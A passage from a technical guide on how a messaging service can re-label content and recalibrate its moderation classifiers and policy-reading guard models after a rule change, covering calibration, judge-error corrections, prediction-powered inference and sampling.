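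PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Song and colleagues' own model, which they trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. The first shuffles the order and names of the policies so that the model can't rely on either. The second uses boundary pairs, which show the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. In addition to the usual penalty for a wrong answer, each pair incurs

pair loss = max(0, m − [score for "block" under the blocking policy − score for "block" under the allowing policy])

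where m is the required gap. The loss is zero only when the blocking policy raises the "block" score by at least m. This is stricter than rewarding each answer separately, since what matters is how far the score moves when the policy changes.

Removing the pair loss lowers F1 from 76.9 to 59.2, below the 72.9 the model reached after the first stage. The second stage had a more mixed effect on flips. It raised the Policy Shift Score from 57.5 to 70.4 on policies held out of training but lowered it from 83.1 to 73.8 on policies seen in training, so the average rose by only about two points. The held-out result matters more to an operator who expects to edit the policy.

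In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how models trained on a single policy perform under others. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, contains pairs of nearly identical images, one with the harmful detail edited out, such as a weapon turned into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that prohibits even a kiss. A model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy scored 100% on that policy and 0 on the other four, because every training label was "safe". QwenGuard-7B, a safety model, is a more realistic case. It scores 84.6 on the benchmark built around its training policy but averages 32.8 on SafeEditBench, where an untuned general model averages 48.7.

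Piao and colleagues trained their own model by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that were correct under the supplied policy. The best version reached only 49.4 on SafeEditBench. Another version, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, scores 4.0 on flips in the table above. It does much better than QwenGuard on other safety tests but evidently did not learn to change its verdicts when the policy changes.

Text classifiers have similar trouble. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first. For DynaGuard-8B, a model built to read policies, it changed in only 36%. An operator who used DynaGuard-8B after lifting a ban would still block most of the newly allowed content.

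*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how systems treat slurs that the targeted community has reclaimed. Only the systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered, and explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence that its decisions reflect an edit to the policy.

*SafePyramid*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), is the largest test for text, with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. A model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Adding exceptions and conditions reduced this to 35.3%, and rewriting the policies around invented concepts reduced it to 12.9%. With 20 rules, 54% could mean about 97% accuracy on each rule. An operator who only needs to know whether any rule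 was broken can also tolerate some confusion between rules. Models released since June 2026 may well do better. Still, the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is a concern because many real edits add an exception to an existing ban.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning shouldn't change any verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on models that judge whether AI agents have behaved safely. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the meaning. The researchers also reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from the effect of rewriting.

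Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning flipped between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond chance in four small models. The most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions out of individual rules into a section at the top, which flipped up to 9.1%. Real policy revisions make similar changes. For example, Anthropic gathered existing restrictions under a new heading in 2026. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all of them towards "safe", so the models also respond to meaning. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra flips after rewriting, although repeated runs of the same prompt gave different verdicts 6.3% of the time.

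Those percentages would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models increasingly detailed instructions and found that 95% and 96% of their decisions on random posts never changed. Most random posts are harmless under any wording of the instructions, but if 4% of verdicts changed on the messaging service, that would still be 4,000 messages a day, twice the number relabeled by the ban on comparisons.

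Designers respond by varying the policy's wording during training. CoPE's training policies differ in phrasing as well as strictness. Li and colleagues try never to show their model the same list of rules twice, having found that reordering the rules alone cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

Better drafting can also improve a classifier's performance. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), an unchanged model's average F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.792 when it was given fuller policies researched and written by an automated system. But an editor who only wants to clarify a rule can therefore change the error rates too. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that prompts containing moderation rules are too unstable to use without evaluation.

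### Scores and thresholds under a new policy

A model that answers 0 or 1 computes a probability for each token. An operator who can see these probabilities can use the one for the "violating" token as a score and set a threshold on it, but the scores may not be calibrated.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the calibration of six general-purpose models on seven safety benchmarks. All were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.13 to 0.37. Four dedicated safety models were somewhat better calibrated on average. Temperature scaling, the standard remedy, reduced the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with one temperature fitted per model.

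That fix is easy to apply, but it needs labelled examples. Hu kept the instructions the same throughout, so did not test whether a temperature fitted under one policy still works under the next. Calibration did vary between benchmarks, which define unsafe content differently, so there is some reason to expect it to vary between policies. About half of Hu's items were harmful, so an operator who finds violations in only 1% of items would also have to correct for the lower base rate. Rescaling also would not have helped one model that flagged 85% of harmless items, because changing the temperature cannot move a score across 0.5.

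Some systems' interfaces don't provide token probabilities. Hu, for example, could get only a verdict and a stated confidence from GPT-5.4-mini. An operator who has only hard verdicts has no threshold to raise when reviewers are overloaded or to lower when misses become more harmful.

There are several ways to get an adjustable setting back:

- Ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu found these ratings better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but worse at identifying which decisions were likely to be wrong.
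- Make the policy text stricter or more lenient. CoPE's training covers a range of strictness for this purpose. But the strict-to-lenient switch in Weng and colleagues' test flipped at least a third of verdicts for nearly every model, so this is a much coarser control than a threshold.
- Let past decisions vote. Lu and colleagues' CaseLaw system, set out in *Case as Judge* (2026), finds similar posts in a library of labelled cases and applies a threshold to their votes. After an edit, the operator relabels the affected cases and leaves the model and its prompt alone.

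### Cost

Reasoning about every message takes a lot of compute. In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-35B took about 0.12 seconds per image without written reasoning and 13 seconds with it, though reasoning raised its Policy Shift Score from 18.6 to 29.8. At 13 seconds each, 100,000 messages a day would require 15 copies of the model running around the clock if each handled one message at a time. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning in recent launches.

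Smaller models cost less to run. CoPE answers in under 0.2 seconds on a single data-centre GPU, which is fast enough for a service of this size. However, Chakrabarti and colleagues, who developed CoPE, put the limit for real-time filtering at 0.1 seconds. Li and colleagues replace written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, which makes their model about 11 times as fast as a similar one that reasons in words. PolicyShiftGuard usually answers in five tokens or fewer and takes 0.16 seconds. Song and colleagues found that training it to reason in writing made it slower and less accurate.

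OpenAI's solution is to run smaller, faster classifiers first and send its Safety Reasoner only the content they select. In some cases it also runs the reasoner in the background and intervenes afterwards. If the messaging service used its old classifier as the first stage, at the existing threshold, the policy reader would process 2,470 messages a day instead of 100,000. But 1,400 of the 2,000 newly banned comparisons, and 100 threats, would never reach it. Until the operator lowered the first-stage threshold or refitted the old classifier to the new rules, even a policy reader that made no mistakes would have a recall of 50%, the same as the old classifier alone.

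## Labelling content under the new rules with few human decisions

Resetting the threshold or refitting the old classifier requires messages labelled under the new rules. On the day the rules change, the messaging service has hardly any of these, but it has plenty labelled under the old rules. In the running example, 98% of the old labels are still correct, so the operator only has to find the other 2%.

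### Which labels move the calibration curve

Take all the messages with a given score. The ones that violate the new policy are those that violated the old policy, plus those the edit newly forbids, minus those it newly allows. Dividing by the number of messages with that score gives

new violating share = old violating share + share newly forbidden − share newly allowed

Of the 2,470 flagged messages, 36% were threats and another 24% were comparisons, so the share under the new rules is 61% (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). For unflagged messages, the share is 0.10% + 1.44% = 1.54%. Both shares match the true values.

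The first term on the right is the old calibration curve, which the operator already has. If the traffic has also changed, that curve needs its own correction first. The other two terms involve only changed items, and an edit often needs just one of them, because widening the definition only forbids more content, while narrowing it or adding an exception only allows more.

Narrowing the definition of unacceptable content takes much less review than widening it. Suppose a service that banned both threats and comparisons lifts the ban on comparisons. Every message whose label changes is among those that reviewers marked as violating, so in a stored random sample of 10,000 messages, reviewers need to reread only about 300. If the service had instead banned only threats and then added comparisons, the messages to relabel would be among the 9,900 that reviewers had marked as allowed.

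### Re-running rules on stored facts

An operator who has stored facts about each item, as well as a verdict, may be able to relabel the items under new rules without reading them again. For their image benchmark, Song and colleagues recorded 53 facts about each of 8,973 images. Three vision-language models decided each fact by majority vote, and all three agreed 97.5% of the time.

The formulas that turn these facts into decisions use some as triggers, such as real graphic violence, and others as exemptions, such as a news context. The social-media policy blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. The policy for schools blocks combat sports outright. Switching policies changes the label of a boxing photograph without anyone looking at it, and a computer can relabel a whole archive this way in moments.

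If the formula misstates the policy, the new labels will be wrong. The written social-media policy on nudity allows medical and educational content, but its formula exempts only art, culture and sport, so it blocks an anatomical photograph showing genitals. People who judged the benchmark's images without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% of the time on one half of the test and 90% on the other. Some of the disagreements are presumably human mistakes, since a separate audit found 95% of the items acceptable.

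Missing facts are a bigger problem. Song and colleagues' formulas treat an unknown fact as absent, so a missing trigger lets an image through and a missing exemption blocks it. None of their facts ended up unknown, but an edit can depend on a fact that nobody thought to record. If the messaging service stored whether each message contained a threat, but nothing about comparisons, re-running the rules after an edit about comparisons would find no changed items, just as it would if the edit had only reworded the policy.

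Recording the right topic may not be enough either. In January 2025, Meta kept its ban on comparing people to animals in its most severe tier but removed comparisons to filth from that tier. A database with a single field for "dehumanising comparison" could not reproduce that change, because it would not record what people were compared to.

### How European banks changed the definition of default

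Banks have already done this kind of relabelling on a large scale. Their risk models estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and regulators decide what counts as a default. The European Banking Authority interpreted the definition in a new way in *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2017), which applied from 1 January 2021. Under the new interpretation, a loan recorded as sound in a bank's historical data might count as a default, or the reverse.

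Under the guidelines, banks had to adjust their historical data to the new definition "where possible", then assess how much this changed their risk estimates and capital requirements. They also had to add a margin of conservatism for distortions caused by inconsistent definitions in the old data.

One part of the definition suits this treatment well because it is based on the number of days since a borrower missed a payment of more than a minimum size. Once that number passes the limit, normally 90 days, the guidelines allow no expert judgement. A bank with dated payment records can recompute it for any past loan. The other part depends on whether the borrower is unlikely to pay, based on signs such as the bank booking a loss because the loan's quality has declined. That is harder to reconstruct if nobody recorded the signs at the time.

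Banks could adopt the new definition of default and recalibrate their models at the same time, or adopt the definition first and recalibrate later. Either way, the European Banking Authority expected them to keep reviewing the margin of conservatism in their estimates until they had enough data under a single definition. A platform could similarly assume a violation rate near the top of the plausible range until it has labels made under the new rules.

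The definition of default has continued to change since then. The European Banking Authority (EBA) published *Guidelines on amending Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2026) in the summer, and the European Central Bank's guide to internal models (ECB, 2026) has a section on adjusting risk estimates after such changes.

Payment records contain only dates and amounts, and a computer cannot work out from those whether a message compares people to vermin. A person or a model has to read the message.

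### Reading the same messages under both policies

A judge is a model that an operator runs offline to read a policy and label messages according to it. If the judge gives a stored message different verdicts under the old and new policies, that message is a candidate changed item.

Comparing violation rates under the old and new policies removes much of the judge's error. Suppose that under either policy the judge catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of allowed messages (its specificity). If the true violation rates are 1% under the old policy and 3% under the new one, the judge's measured rates will be 2.88% and 4.64%. Both are far too high, but they differ by 1.76 percentage points, fairly close to the true difference of 2, because false positives inflate both rates by almost the same amount.

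When an edit widens the definition of unacceptable content, any verdict that moves from violating to allowed is a mistake. If such mistakes come only from the judge's inconsistency between runs, they should be about equally common in both directions. So if 200 verdicts move from violating to allowed, the operator can expect about 200 mistakes among those that moved from allowed to violating.

Judges that rely too little on the policy text will miss some of the items whose labels should change. This is a risk because many verdicts stay the same even when a rule is removed. The judge also has only the information the operator gives it. If an edit exempts news organisations but the stored message doesn't include who posted it, rewording the policy won't help.

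### Comparing two wordings of one policy

People still have to settle the doubtful cases, and a method that Chakrabarti and colleagues call binocular labelling is a way to find them. The team used it to build the training data for CoPE, their policy-reading model:

1. Write a policy, then have a language model rewrite it with the same meaning in different words. Correct the result by hand.
2. Label the same texts under both wordings with an automated judge. Theirs was SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4.
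3. Accept every label on which the two wordings agree. People read only the rest and decide which label is more faithful to the original policy.
4. Use those cases to clarify the policy, and repeat until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

If two wordings each mark 300 of 10,000 messages as violating, an F1 of 0.9 between them means that both mark the same 270. Each marks another 30 that the other doesn't, so people have to read 60 messages instead of 10,000.

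For small policy edits, the team kept the rest of the policy unchanged, relabelled the same content, and reviewed the labels that changed. An operator can combine the two methods, using paraphrases to find where the new policy is unclear and comparing old and new labels to find what it changed.

When the judge's labels agree under two wordings, this shows that it interpreted both in the same way, but the labels can still be wrong. A judge that doesn't recognise a coded comparison will pass it under both wordings, and no person will see it. The procedure saves labour by skipping messages whose labels agree, so it cannot measure how often those labels are wrong.

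### Correcting for the judge's error rates

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the 4.64% with adjusted classify and count, putting the judge in place of the classifier. The sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2%, or one minus the specificity:

violation rate = (4.64% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 3.0%

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating prevalence from imperfect tests.

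*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the denominator (sensitivity minus false-positive rate), which is known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A J of 0.88 increases sampling errors only slightly, but a J of 0.2 would multiply them by five.

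The correction works even if violations are far more common in the human-labelled messages than in the traffic, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. A policy edit can change those error rates. Suppose the operator measured the judge's sensitivity as 90% under the old policy, when all violations were threats. If the judge catches only 60% of the newly banned comparisons, its sensitivity under the new policy is 70%, and it flags 4.04% of messages. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 2.3%, when the true rate is 3%.

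Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. Two judges marked biology answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. One judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics, the second judge was much more consistent, at 0.64 and 0.67. In one of the two subjects, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Carrying error rates over from the old policy is therefore risky, even when the judge hasn't changed.

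### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach doesn't estimate error rates at all. The judge labels everything, people label a small random sample of the same traffic, and the operator measures how far apart the two are on that sample:

violation rate = judge's rate on all messages + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

If violating content is labelled 1 and allowed content 0, the judge's rate equals, on average, the true rate plus the judge's average error. Subtracting the sample estimate of that error gives an estimate of the true rate that is correct on average, however bad the judge is. Researchers call this prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to search results and presents it as an alternative to building better judges.

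Suppose the judge marks 4.64% of the day's 100,000 messages as violations, and people label a random sample of 1,000 of the day's messages. They find 30 violations, or 3.0%. The judge marked 27 of these and wrongly marked 19 other messages, or 4.6% of the sample. Its rate on the sample is 1.6 percentage points too high, so the estimate for the whole day is 4.64 − 1.6 = 3.04%.

Its uncertainty has two independent parts:

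variance = variance of judge's labels ÷ number of messages + variance of (human − judge) ÷ number of human labels

The first part is tiny because the judge has read so many messages. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the total on each side of the estimate, which here gives a range of about 2.1% to 4.0%.

The second part also shows when the judge is useful. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 per label. The difference between the human and judge labels is zero except where the judge is wrong, so its variance is roughly the judge's error rate. The judge therefore helps only if its error rate is lower than the share of messages that violate the rule. In the example, it is wrong on 2.2% of messages, just under the 3% that violate the rule. If its specificity were 97%, the operator would do better to ignore it. For a rule that 0.002% of traffic breaks, the judge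 would help only if it made fewer than about two mistakes per 100,000 messages.

A refinement known as PPI++ avoids this trap by giving the judge a weight:

violation rate = human rate on sample + weight × (judge's rate on all messages − judge's rate on sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and here it is 0.57. With 1,000 random human labels, the methods compare as follows:

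| Method | Standard error of the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.54 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.53 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.48 points |
| PPI++ | 0.38 points |

PPI++ does about as well as 2,000 human labels would alone, while Rogan–Gladen barely improves on the 1,000 labels alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, PPI++ is at least as precise as the original PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. They also show that no other standard method can beat PPI++ for yes-or-no labels.

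Their test on real data is less encouraging. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, for correction. The uncorrected judges were so biased that in three of six cases their 90% intervals never contained the true value. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But 45 human votes alone would give a width of about 0.25, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

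Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They tried seven judges on data from the same website, and none beat human votes alone, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did beat human votes alone on an easier benchmark. Judging whether a message breaks a written rule is probably easier than predicting which answer people will like. But violations are much rarer than preferred answers, so the judge must be much more accurate.

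Prediction-powered inference also needs the human labels to come from the same traffic as the judge's. Suppose the operator reuses a training set in which half of the messages violate the new policy. The judge marks 46% of the set as violating, which is 4 points too low, and adding those 4 points to the judge's 4.64% rate on live traffic gives an estimate of 8.6%. Rogan–Gladen would still return 3%, provided the judge's error rates were the same on the training set and the traffic. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the operator has labels from a fresh random sample, but not necessarily when the labels come from elsewhere.

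That sample cannot be very small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that requires at least 15 human labels, because with fewer than about that many, prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics. The minimum should be far higher when violations are rare. If 3% of messages violate the rules, a random sample of 15 has only a 37% chance of containing any violation.

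### Where to spend human decisions

Most labels in a random sample are wasted on messages that no policy edit could affect. Comparing the judge's verdicts under the old and new policies helps the operator choose more useful messages to label. Suppose that, out of 100,000 messages, the judge changes its verdict from allowed to violating on 2,000, of which 1,800 are actually newly banned comparisons. The remaining 98,000 messages include another 200. The operator can get 500 human decisions and wants to estimate the share of traffic whose label changed. The true share is 2%.

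| How the operator spends 500 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| At random from all traffic | 0.63 points |
| 250 where the readings differ, 250 from the rest | 0.28 points |
| 60 where the readings differ, 440 from the rest | 0.22 points |
| All 500 where the readings differ | 0.03 points, but the estimate is 0.2 points too low |

The third row follows Neyman allocation, which Wu and Resnick suggest for choosing which classifier scores to label. It gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the labels within it. Messages with differing verdicts are 2% of traffic and get 12% of the labels. Most labels still go to the rest, because even a small error rate there applies to 98,000 messages. With this split, 500 labels are as informative as nearly 3,900 labels on randomly chosen messages.

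The operator then has to weight each decision by the number of messages it represents, which is about 33 for each of the 60 and 223 for each of the 440. If people confirm that 54 of the 60 changed label and find one change among the 440, the estimate is 54 × 33.3 + 1 × 223 ≈ 2,020 messages, or 2.0% of traffic. Without weights, the estimate would be 55 out of 500, or 11%. Chen and colleagues sketch the same adjustment for prediction-powered inference, dividing each gap between the human label and its predicted value by the probability that the message was chosen for labelling.

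There is a 41% chance that the 440 messages contain no changed items. The usual formula would then wrongly give zero uncertainty for the rest. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit at 3 ÷ 440, or 0.7% of the rest, so as many as 670 comparisons could remain there. To narrow this range, the operator could run a deliberately broad search, such as one for messages that mention both an ethnic group and an animal, and sample those messages more heavily as a third group.

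The methods above estimate only one overall rate for all traffic. Tasche showed that many calibration curves fit the same overall rate, so the operator also has to divide the sample by score. About a quarter of flagged messages are changed items, so labelling 100 at random would estimate that share to within roughly 4 points. Unflagged messages need many more labels, because only 1.44% of them changed.

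### Blind spots that the judge shares with the classifier

A judge used to find messages that the classifier misses may miss them too, since both may have learned from similar text. The classifier may even have learned from a language model's labels, as CoPE largely did. There is little direct evidence on how often safety classifiers and judges fail on the same messages, but Fiedler's results show that a judge's errors depend heavily on what it is judging, so there is little reason to assume that they are independent of the classifier's.

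Suppose the judge recognises every threat and all 600 comparisons that the classifier flags, but only half of the 1,400 it misses. If we ignore false positives, the judge finds 2,300 violations, of which the classifier flagged 1,500. The operator would conclude recall is 65%, when it is 50%.

Human labels can correct this, but only if some of them come from messages that both the classifier and the judge let through. In this example, 700 of those 96,730 messages are violations. A random sample of 400 would contain about three violations on average, and would contain none about 5% of the time. If people read only the messages on which two readings or two wordings disagree, they will never see these 700. A second judge from another developer would help to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's, and the operator needs human labels to check that too.

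Reviewers make mistakes too, and every method in this section treats their decisions as correct. If they wrongly mark 1% of allowed messages as violating, the estimated violation rate settles near 4% instead of 3%, however many messages they read. And if they don't know a new code word for an ethnic group, they too will label comparisons that use it as allowed.

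## Refitting an existing classifier to the new rules

Once the messaging service's operator has a few thousand messages labelled under the new rules, it can start correcting the classifier. The easiest correction is to map the old scores to new probabilities. Other corrections use information inside the classifier that the score doesn't reflect, or retrain the classifier. The right correction for a rule change depends mostly on whether the old score already separates newly banned content from allowed content.

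### Three ways to map old scores to new ones

Platt scaling starts from the log-odds of the old score, z = log(score ÷ (1 − score)), and fits two numbers, a and b:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

The operator chooses the a and b that make the new labels most probable. Changing b moves every score up or down, and changing a spreads the scores out or pulls them together. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0 and a is 1 ÷ T, so the operator fits only T.

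Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve among all those that never fall as the score rises, without assuming a formula. It sorts the labelled messages by score. Wherever a group has a higher violating share than the group above it, the method merges the two and assigns them their combined share. It repeats this until no such pair is left. Suppose 120 of the 200 messages in one score band violate the new policy, but only 30 of the 100 in the band above do, because the policy now exempts news reports that quote threats. Isotonic regression gives all 300 messages an estimated 50% probability of violating the policy.

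In the running example, the correct new scores are 61% for flagged messages and 1.5% for the rest. With enough labels, both Platt scaling and isotonic regression recover these scores. Temperature scaling works best at a temperature of about 1.7, which gives unflagged messages 1.6% but raises flagged ones only from 36% to 42%.

Real scores take many values, so Platt scaling and isotonic regression also give different results. If most of the newly banned comparisons have middling scores, the true curve has a bump that Platt scaling's two parameters cannot reproduce. Isotonic regression can follow any rising shape, but small samples can easily make it inaccurate. A random sample of 100 unflagged messages has a 21% chance of containing no violations, and isotonic regression would then give them all a probability of zero.

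### Why recalibration cannot change the ranking

A strictly increasing map g, such as Platt scaling with a > 0, preserves the order of the old scores. A violating message that scored below an allowed one therefore still does. AUC depends only on this order, so it stays the same.

By the same argument, a threshold of g(t) on the new scale flags exactly the messages that t flagged on the old one. The operator could therefore get any combination of recall and precision that recalibration offers by moving the old threshold instead. Isotonic regression can turn a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which may change the AUC slightly, but it cannot put the pair in the right order.

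The policy edit lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.745 because it changed which messages count as violating. Applying an increasing function to the classifier's scores will not raise it.

Changing only the classifier's threshold is harmless if the new rules change only how severe content must be to be banned. Suppose a classifier gives severe insults high scores, moderate ones middling scores and friendly banter low scores. If the operator extends a ban on severe insults to moderate ones, the newly banned messages already score just below the old threshold, so lowering it catches them with few mistakes.

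The other extreme is a new category on a subject the classifier never learned about. If messages in that category get the same distribution of scores as harmless ones, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of them also flags 80% of the harmless messages.

### The price of a lower threshold

Dehumanising comparisons are somewhere in between. The classifier flags 30% of them and only 1% of harmless messages, so its score does contain some information about them. Suppose a band of scores just below the threshold contains another 50% of the comparisons, 5% of the harmless messages and none of the missed threats. Lowering the threshold to include this band has the following effect:

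| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 83% |
| Precision | 61% | 30% |
| Flag rate | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Missed violations per day | 1,500 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged messages per day | 970 | 5,820 |

Reviewers would have to read 5,850 more messages a day to find 1,000 more violations. Only 17% of messages in the band are violations, so flagging them is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm. That trade-off may be acceptable if the operator sends flagged messages to reviewers, but probably not if it blocks them automatically.

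The operator would not have spotted this problem from the AUC, which is a respectable 0.875 for separating comparisons from harmless messages with the three score levels used here. There are nearly 49 harmless messages for every comparison, so even a 5% error rate on the harmless messages produces more false flags than correct ones. The violating share just below the threshold is a better guide, and estimating it takes only a few hundred labels.

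Choosing a threshold on a small sample is also risky, because the one that looks best there often does so by chance. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) measured this on six datasets, four of them about safety. They limited the share of violating content among the items a model let through (or, for search results, the share of relevant items among those it discarded). Thresholds that met the limit on the labelled sample broke it on test data 52% of the time. A method called Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test supports it, broke the limit 8% of the time, but in 129 of 282 settings it accepted no threshold.

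Checking a threshold can require many labelled messages when violations are rare. To show with 90% confidence that less than 1% of unflagged messages are violating, the operator must label at least 230 of them and find no violations. The true share at the lower threshold is 0.55%, so a sample of 230 would contain at least one violation about 72% of the time, and the operator would then have to label more.

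### How well calibrated existing classifiers are

Most published measurements concern guard models, which are language models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found them overconfident. Most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. The lowest average calibration error was 0.14 for classifying prompts and 0.11 for classifying responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 0.35.

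Newer guard models are not clearly better than older ones. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured 12 existing guard models on seven datasets and found average errors between 0.10 and 0.26. Llama Guard 4 had an error of 0.13, compared with 0.10 for its predecessor, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 0.14. Their own model had the lowest error, at 0.09. It hides some of the words in a message and checks whether they are easier to guess assuming the message is safe or assuming it is unsafe, instead of predicting a verdict.

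Some of the miscalibration these studies report is probably a mismatch between the benchmark's rules and the model's. Each benchmark defines unsafe content in its own way, and a guard model that learned a different definition will be confidently wrong wherever the two differ. In Hu's tests, for example, ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of harmful items and had the highest calibration error of the four dedicated guards, 0.18.

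Temperatures may not carry over well from one definition to another either. Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a small set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them, then used it on the other benchmarks. The average error on prompts fell by at most two percentage points. On responses, the change ranged from a three-point fall to a three-point rise. Hu, who fitted and tested temperatures on the same mix of benchmarks, reduced the error far more. The two studies mostly used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests fitting a new temperature after a policy edit.

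A poorly calibrated classifier can still rank prompts very well. In Messoudi and Mansar's tests, the smallest Qwen3Guard had a calibration error of 0.47 but an AUC of 0.97 on a set of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a chatbot's input to hijack it. With a threshold of 0.15, it accepted every harmless prompt, but 48% of the prompts it accepted were attacks. With a better threshold, chosen using Learn Then Test, it still accepted 93% of the harmless prompts, and attacks fell to 13.5% of what it accepted. When a classifier ranks prompts this well, the operator only needs to recalibrate it.

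Some classifiers produce few intermediate scores, which leaves little to recalibrate. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning were almost exactly 0 or 1. Limiting false positives to 1% left it with only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had a calibration error of 0.043, and fitting a single temperature reduced that to 0.015.

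### Regime-Conditional Verification

A classifier's score reduces everything it has computed about a message to one number. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) instead uses what the classifier computed before that step. Its guard models are built on language models trained on general text, so they may represent features of a message that don't affect their verdicts. For instance, a classifier might detect that a message compares people to vermin even though it was never trained to flag such comparisons.

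The method leaves the classifier as it is and adds a small layer on top:

1. Run the classifier on items labelled under the operator's policy. For each one, save the verdict and the internal state behind it, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers depending on the model.
2. Split the items by verdict. For each group, fit a probe, here a logistic regression, that uses the internal state to predict whether the verdict is correct under the operator's policy.
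3. Calibrate each probe with Platt scaling on labelled items that it hasn't seen.
4. On live traffic, send each item to the probe for its verdict. If the estimated probability that the verdict is correct is below 0.5, flip the verdict.

The reason for splitting is that a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

Sandoval and Topcu prove that a single calibration map can't serve both groups when they differ. Take all items to which a shared probe gives the same score. The best single map reports the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by their sizes:

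reported accuracy = share of "safe" verdicts × their accuracy + share of "unsafe" verdicts × their accuracy

Suppose 90% of these items have "safe" verdicts, which are right 95% of the time, and 10% have "unsafe" verdicts, which are right only 40% of the time. The map assigns every verdict an 89.5% chance of being right. That is close for the "safe" verdicts but far too high for the "unsafe" ones, because the average is always further from the accuracy of the smaller group. As a result, the flip rule doesn't flip the "unsafe" verdicts, even though most of them are wrong.

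Separate probes, however, improve accuracy far more than separate maps. Once each verdict had its own probe, giving each its own calibration map changed average accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points. Separate probes with a shared map were 0.8 to 5.3 points more accurate than one shared probe. A shared probe has to combine features in the same way for both verdicts, even though a feature such as a dehumanising comparison makes a "safe" verdict more likely to be wrong and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right. Separate maps could reverse the probe's direction for one verdict, but they could not give the features different relative weights.

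### Results on six pairs of classifiers and datasets

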